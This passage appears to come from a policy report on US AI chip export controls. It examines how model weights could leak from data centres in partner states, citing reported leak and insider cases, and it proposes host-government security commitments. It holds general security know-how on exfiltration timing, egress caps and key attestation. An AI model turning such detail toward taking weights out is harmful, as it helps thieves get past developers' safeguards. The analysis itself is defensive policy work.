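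These are promises and predictions made within weeks of the rule, while both governments were asking for chips. Resentment would more likely appear later, in slower answers to American requests or fewer joint inspections. BIS could measure any slowdown by comparing how long Singapore and Taiwan take to reply before and after November 2026.

Nuclear diplomacy provides older evidence. Egypt has long refused to sign the Additional Protocol on inspections while Israel stays outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It gives this unequal treatment as its reason, although it might have refused anyway. In *International Security* in 2012, the political scientist Jeffrey Knopf asked the broader question of whether other countries would do more against proliferation if the nuclear powers disarmed as they had promised. He thought the effect was probably real but modest and varied by country.

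The United Arab Emirates had equal treatment written into its 2009 nuclear agreement with the United States. It gave up enriching uranium, but it could ask to renegotiate if Washington offered another country in the Middle East better terms. After the 2015 deal with Iran accepted Iranian enrichment, an American congressman said the Emirati ambassador had told him that the Emirates no longer felt bound by its promise. The unequal terms damaged goodwill, but the Emirates did not begin enriching, perhaps because it still wanted foreign help with its reactors. Malaysia and Singapore, which want American chips, could ask for the same kind of clause.

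Research on sanctions suggests that leniency may also make the favoured country less cooperative. In *Busted Sanctions* (2015), the political scientist Bryan Early studied American sanctions since 1950 and found that close allies were often among the countries that undercut them most by trading with the target. Part of his explanation is that allies expect Washington to value the relationship too much to punish them. He did not study chips or test whether a government cooperates less after seeing another get better terms. But if his finding carries over, leniency may do more harm in the favoured country than resentment does in the others. That is a reason for BIS to inspect data centres in Abu Dhabi as often as those in Johor.

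## Leaked or stolen model weights

An inspector can count the servers in a data centre in Abu Dhabi or Johor, but cannot tell from the count whether someone has copied the model running on them. To serve customers from a data centre, a developer normally has to store a copy of the model's weights there, so each new site, including those in partner states, is another place from which the weights can leak.

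Unlike a smuggled server, model weights can be copied without anything going missing, and the copy can cross a border as ordinary internet traffic. Police who find one copy cannot tell how many others exist.

### Two hours to copy, two servers to run

A large model might have a trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. At one byte each, they take up one terabyte, which would fit on a pocket-sized drive. A one-gigabit-per-second connection would transfer them in about 2.2 hours.

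Two hours may be long enough for someone to notice the copying, because a data centre that answers questions in text sends out little else. If it sends 1,000 replies a second at 4 kilobytes each, its normal outgoing traffic is 4 megabytes a second. If the operator capped traffic at twice that, a thief using all the spare capacity would need almost three days to copy a terabyte. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, said in May 2025 that it was introducing limits on outgoing traffic. Such limits don't stop an employee from carrying the weights out on a drive, and a site that also sends out video would need a much higher cap.

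Training a model of this size takes thousands of chips, but running it takes few. Thirteen H100s, with 80 gigabytes of memory each, could hold a terabyte of weights, and two ordinary eight-chip servers would have some room to spare. At the price in Greg Lui's order, the two servers would cost about $560,000. A Chinese company could also rent them in Malaysia. Sixteen H100s come to about 250,000 TPP, roughly 2 per cent of the amount that triggers the new American limit on renting. Serving millions of customers would take far more chips, but a small research group would not need to do that. Chip controls therefore offer much less protection once the weights have leaked.

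The developer also cannot supervise how a thief uses the model. Anthropic banned accounts in 2026 after finding that people had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Anthropic could not have banned anyone running a stolen copy on their own machines.

Stolen weights probably give less of an advantage as models with published weights improve, so a leak does most of its damage in the first months. The Chinese developer Moonshot, for example, publishes the weights of its Kimi K3 model, which it says trails the best closed models overall but beats some of them at particular tasks.

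### The law that still applies

The Diffusion Rule included a control on closed-model weights, which BIS classified as 4E091, and a companion rule covered weights that foreign companies had trained on chips made with American technology. BIS never enforced either, and Holland & Knight lists both among the provisions that BIS removed in November 2026. The 4E091 control would mainly have affected lawful transfers, such as a developer handing its newest weights to a Malaysian data-centre company, since a thief would not apply for a licence. Since the repeal, a developer can apparently make such a transfer without asking BIS, unless the recipient is on the Entity List or some other general restriction applies.

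Theft itself is still a crime under the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, which sets a maximum of 10 years in prison for stealing a trade secret, or 15 if the thief means to benefit a foreign government. The act covers thefts abroad only if the thief is an American citizen, permanent resident or company, or if some part of the offence took place in the United States. It might not cover a Malaysian technician who copied weights in Johor for a buyer in Shenzhen.

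Malaysia could still try him under its 1997 computer-crime law, and Singapore has a similar law. Copying a company's files without permission is an offence under both, which weakens the two governments' usual reply to Washington. An American extradition request would also have a better chance than in a chip case, since both countries would recognise the crime.

Partner governments have a treaty duty concerning stolen model weights that they do not have for chips. The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property requires members, including Malaysia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, to let companies take legal action against people who dishonestly take their confidential information. It does not require the state to prosecute. A country whose courts will hear a developer's lawsuit probably complies with the agreement, even if the thief has already sent the weights abroad.

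Developers can also write security terms into their contracts with data-centre operators, but these do not bind a thief or the thief's customer. BIS could, however, blacklist a company that ran a stolen model by adding it to the Entity List, and a January 2023 law directs the president to sanction foreigners responsible for significant thefts of American trade secrets that threaten national security.

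### Leaks and near misses

Two early leaks made model weights public. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA models to researchers who applied for access, and within about a week someone had posted the weights for anyone to download. Meta asked websites to remove them, but copies kept circulating. In January 2024 a model called "miqu" appeared on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Arthur Mensch, the head of the French developer Mistral, said it was an old Mistral model that an employee of an early customer had leaked, and that it carried a watermark, a hidden pattern that identifies a copy.

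No leading developer appears to have confirmed the theft of a closed model's weights in 2025 or 2026, but a developer may not know that someone has copied them. The publicly known cases involve other secrets, or access to a model without its weights.

In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and trade-secret theft. *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that he took more than 2,000 pages of documents, including designs for Google's AI chips, while building businesses in China. An FBI official called it the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage.

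The case of Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at OpenAI, bears more directly on partner states. OpenAI's security team found a recording device behind a television in an executive conference room on 30 September 2026. Federal agents arrested Alfozan on 9 October, and prosecutors charged him with illegally intercepting conversations, which carries up to five years in prison. Constantin (2026) noted in *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US* that he is presumed innocent and that prosecutors had not alleged that a foreign government directed him. OpenAI said it had "no indications" at that time that he had improperly accessed or taken weights (Los Angeles Times, *Here’s what we know about the man*, 2026).

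Prosecutors later alleged that a member of the Saudi royal family had been encouraging Alfozan to join an AI initiative in the kingdom, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*. His lawyer denies any foreign plot. The Saudi consulate offered to pay his full bond, and the judge who refused bail on 19 October asked whether Alfozan would be risking anything if it did, according to Metz and Mekelburg's *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail*. By 3 December he was free on a $1 million bond and prosecutors were trying to have it revoked, according to a local report, Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026).

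Consulates often help citizens who are in trouble, so the offer is poor evidence that the Saudi government wanted the recordings. But prosecutors told the court that the United States has no extradition treaty with Saudi Arabia, according to AFP's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*. If someone suspected of stealing weights reached Saudi Arabia, American prosecutors could do little without the Saudi government's help. It would then be fair to judge that government by how it responded.

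Contractors and outside software have been another weak point. In April 2026 Anthropic investigated unauthorised use of Mythos, a model it had offered only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* reported that a worker at a contractor had gained access and shared it with a small group. Anthropic told reporters it had found no compromise of its own systems, according to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*. The group could query Mythos but is not reported to have copied the weights.

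Friendly researchers have since got into both companies' systems or accounts. In July 2026, three researchers in India used Claude models to reach the accounts of some OpenAI users, including employees, in less than three days, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*. In October, researchers at the firm Cathedral found a way into Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours, according to AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026), a machine-compiled summary. Anthropic said the researchers did not reach its weights. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *AI #192*, attributed the breach to flaws in third parties' products.

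Companies that host models for others have also had security lapses. *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (The Hacker News, 2026) reported that researchers discovered in November 2026 that attackers had been stealing users' prompts from three such hosts for months. The thefts show that an attacker can stay inside a hosting company for months, but not that the hosts would have lost a model, because prompts are much smaller than weights and may be easier to take unnoticed.

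Distillation differs from all of these because it imitates a model without copying its weights. A company sends the model large numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. In September 2026, American agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale and suggested that the Chinese government may have known, according to IBTimes UK's *US Names Six Chinese AI Firms* (2026). Distillation needs only the access customers have, so the developer is best placed to detect it and close the accounts. It would be unfair to hold a partner state responsible merely because the original model was running there.

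### The bomb designs on the Tinners' computers

Switzerland has already tried to contain dangerous files. In 2004 its investigators seized computers from Friedrich Tinner and his sons Urs and Marco, engineers who had helped the Khan network supply Libya. *Swiss Smugglers Had Advanced Nuclear Weapons Designs* (Albright, 2008) reports that the encrypted files included designs for nuclear weapons smaller and more advanced than the one Khan had sold to Libya. Officials had sealed the Libyan documents and moved them to Washington, but they could not contain the Tinners' files this way because someone might have copied them many times.

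In 2008, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, warned in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* that much of the network's sensitive information was in electronic form, which made it easier to use and spread. A senior IAEA official doubted that only the Tinners had the designs, and asked how authorities could recover them without knowing who had them. According to a book described in International Business Times' *Book accuses US, Swiss of nuclear cover-up*, hard drives belonging to the family turned up in Thailand, Malaysia and South Africa.

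The Swiss government destroyed nuclear-design material under IAEA supervision in November 2007, according to HeraldNet's *Smugglers had design for advanced warhead, report says*. Albright and Rietz, in *Closing the Tinners' Swiss Criminal Case*, put the total at about 500 gigabytes on more than 80 drives, half the size of the trillion-parameter model above. They wrote that the government acted under American pressure, partly to remove evidence of the Tinner family's work for the CIA, and hoped the prosecution would collapse.

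The destruction didn't even remove all the official copies, because searchers had missed some and Switzerland had shared others with foreign governments and the IAEA. Prosecutors recovered enough to rebuild their case, and the three Tinners pleaded guilty in 2012, with no further time in prison. In 2013, once the judgments were final, the government destroyed its remaining copies under IAEA supervision, except for a few documents on enrichment that it gave to the agency, according to Swissinfo. This could not affect any private copies, and Albright and Rietz had written after the verdict that people suspected the Tinners of still having secret designs.

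Switzerland had arrested the suspects, seized their computers and received help from international inspectors, but it still could not show that every copy of the weapon designs was gone. A partner state would probably do no better with model weights. The harm could also come sooner, because someone who receives stolen weights needs only a few servers to use them. By contrast, the IAEA found no sign that Libya had worked on the weapon design it received, and concluded that Libya could not have made the components.

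### After the file has gone

Prosecuting the people responsible is more promising for weights than for chips, because stealing weights is already a crime in most countries. An engineer with access to weights may also have more to lose than a broker with a shell company. OpenAI, for example, paid Alfozan $385,000 a year and granted him $2.2 million in shares when he joined. But foreign intelligence services could offer more, or use hackers who never leave their own country. Punishing the thief also would not get the model back from the buyer.

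The buyer is easier to punish if it sells access to the public, because the developer could identify the model by a watermark or by patterns in its output. The developer might never detect a military laboratory that used the model in private.

Restricting chip exports to a country is less effective after a leak of weights than after a diversion of chips. If a thief in Johor had already sent a model to Shenzhen, withholding chips from Johor would do nothing about the copy. Refusing to place the next model there would be a sensible precaution, even without proof that the government was at fault. Any wider penalty would be a punishment and would require that proof.

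Even establishing where a copy came from could be difficult. If a developer runs the same model in 20 data centres in eight countries and a copy turns up in Shanghai, nothing in an ordinary file would identify the data centre it came from, and the thief may have taken it from the developer's own offices. The developer could put a slightly different watermark in each site's copy, though a thief might weaken the mark by training the model further. Without such evidence, Washington would have to guess which government to penalise.

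A partner state could also answer that the American company should improve its own security first. The insider cases began at American companies, and the intruders at OpenAI and Anthropic exploited contractors or other firms' software. The United States has removed its only export control on weights, so it cannot accuse Malaysia of failing to enforce that control. These are good arguments against penalising a state simply because a leak happened there, but they would not excuse a government whose police ignored a theft or whose intelligence service carried it out.

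### What a host government could promise

An agreement made before the weights arrive offers more than any of these responses because it can make theft less likely. The developer and the data-centre operator would handle most of the security, and the host government would take the measures that only a state can take.

| Promise by the host government | Who could check | What would count as a breach |
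|---|---|---|
| Treat unauthorised copying of weights as a serious crime | The developer and American prosecutors, from how it handles reports | Refusing to investigate a credible report |
| Never order an operator to hand over weights, or copy them itself | The developer, from access records, though a secret copy might escape notice | An order to an operator or a covert copy |
| Require operators to limit outgoing traffic and keep access records | Testers whom the developer and the government hire together | Leaving known weaknesses unrepaired after a deadline |
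| Report a suspected theft within 24 hours | The developer, if its own monitoring detects the same event | A late or false report |
| Admit joint investigators | The investigators | Refusing or delaying entry |

A partner state's promise not to take the weights itself is the hardest to rely on, since a government can compel companies on its territory and usually has an intelligence service. Estonia dealt with a similar worry in 2017, when it agreed with Luxembourg to keep backup copies of state records in a "data embassy" there. Luxembourg's officials may not enter without Estonia's consent. Saudi Arabia published a draft law in April 2025 that would allow comparable arrangements for foreign data. But a rule that keeps the local police out also protects a thief on the staff, so an agreement on weights would have to let the police in when the developer asked.

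Encryption could reduce how much the developer has to trust the host. The developer would encrypt the weights and release the key only to chips that had proved their identity by attestation, the method Nvidia can use for location checks. If the host government broke its promises, the developer could withhold the key, making the file at that site useless. However, the chips have to decrypt the weights to use them, so a hardware flaw could expose them. Withholding the key also would not help if someone had already taken a readable copy.

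Nobody has a clear mandate to check any of this. BIS set baseline security obligations for data centres approved under the Diffusion Rule, and these were due to take effect on 15 January 2026, according to JD Supra. By then BIS had stopped enforcing the rule, and it later abolished the approvals. Its officers abroad mostly check where goods are. AI also has no counterpart to the IAEA, which could send people to Switzerland who were able to recognise a weapon design.

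Hired testers seem the most practical substitute, given how quickly the outside researchers got into systems at OpenAI and Anthropic. The developer and the host government could pay a team to attack each site every year and report the results to both governments. The team should also test the developer's own offices, since a thief could steal the same weights there. A host would have good reason to insist on that before accepting any penalty for a leak.

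The agreement should penalise a government for hiding a theft or obstructing the investigation, but not for reporting a theft. Otherwise governments would be even more tempted to say nothing than they are with chips, because there would be no missing server to expose them. The European Union already requires companies in important sectors to give an early warning of a serious cyber incident within 24 hours. A warning that fast would usually come too late to stop a two-hour copy, but it might still let police seize a drive or stop a suspect at the airport. Alfozan was arrested nine days after the device was discovered and three days before his flight.
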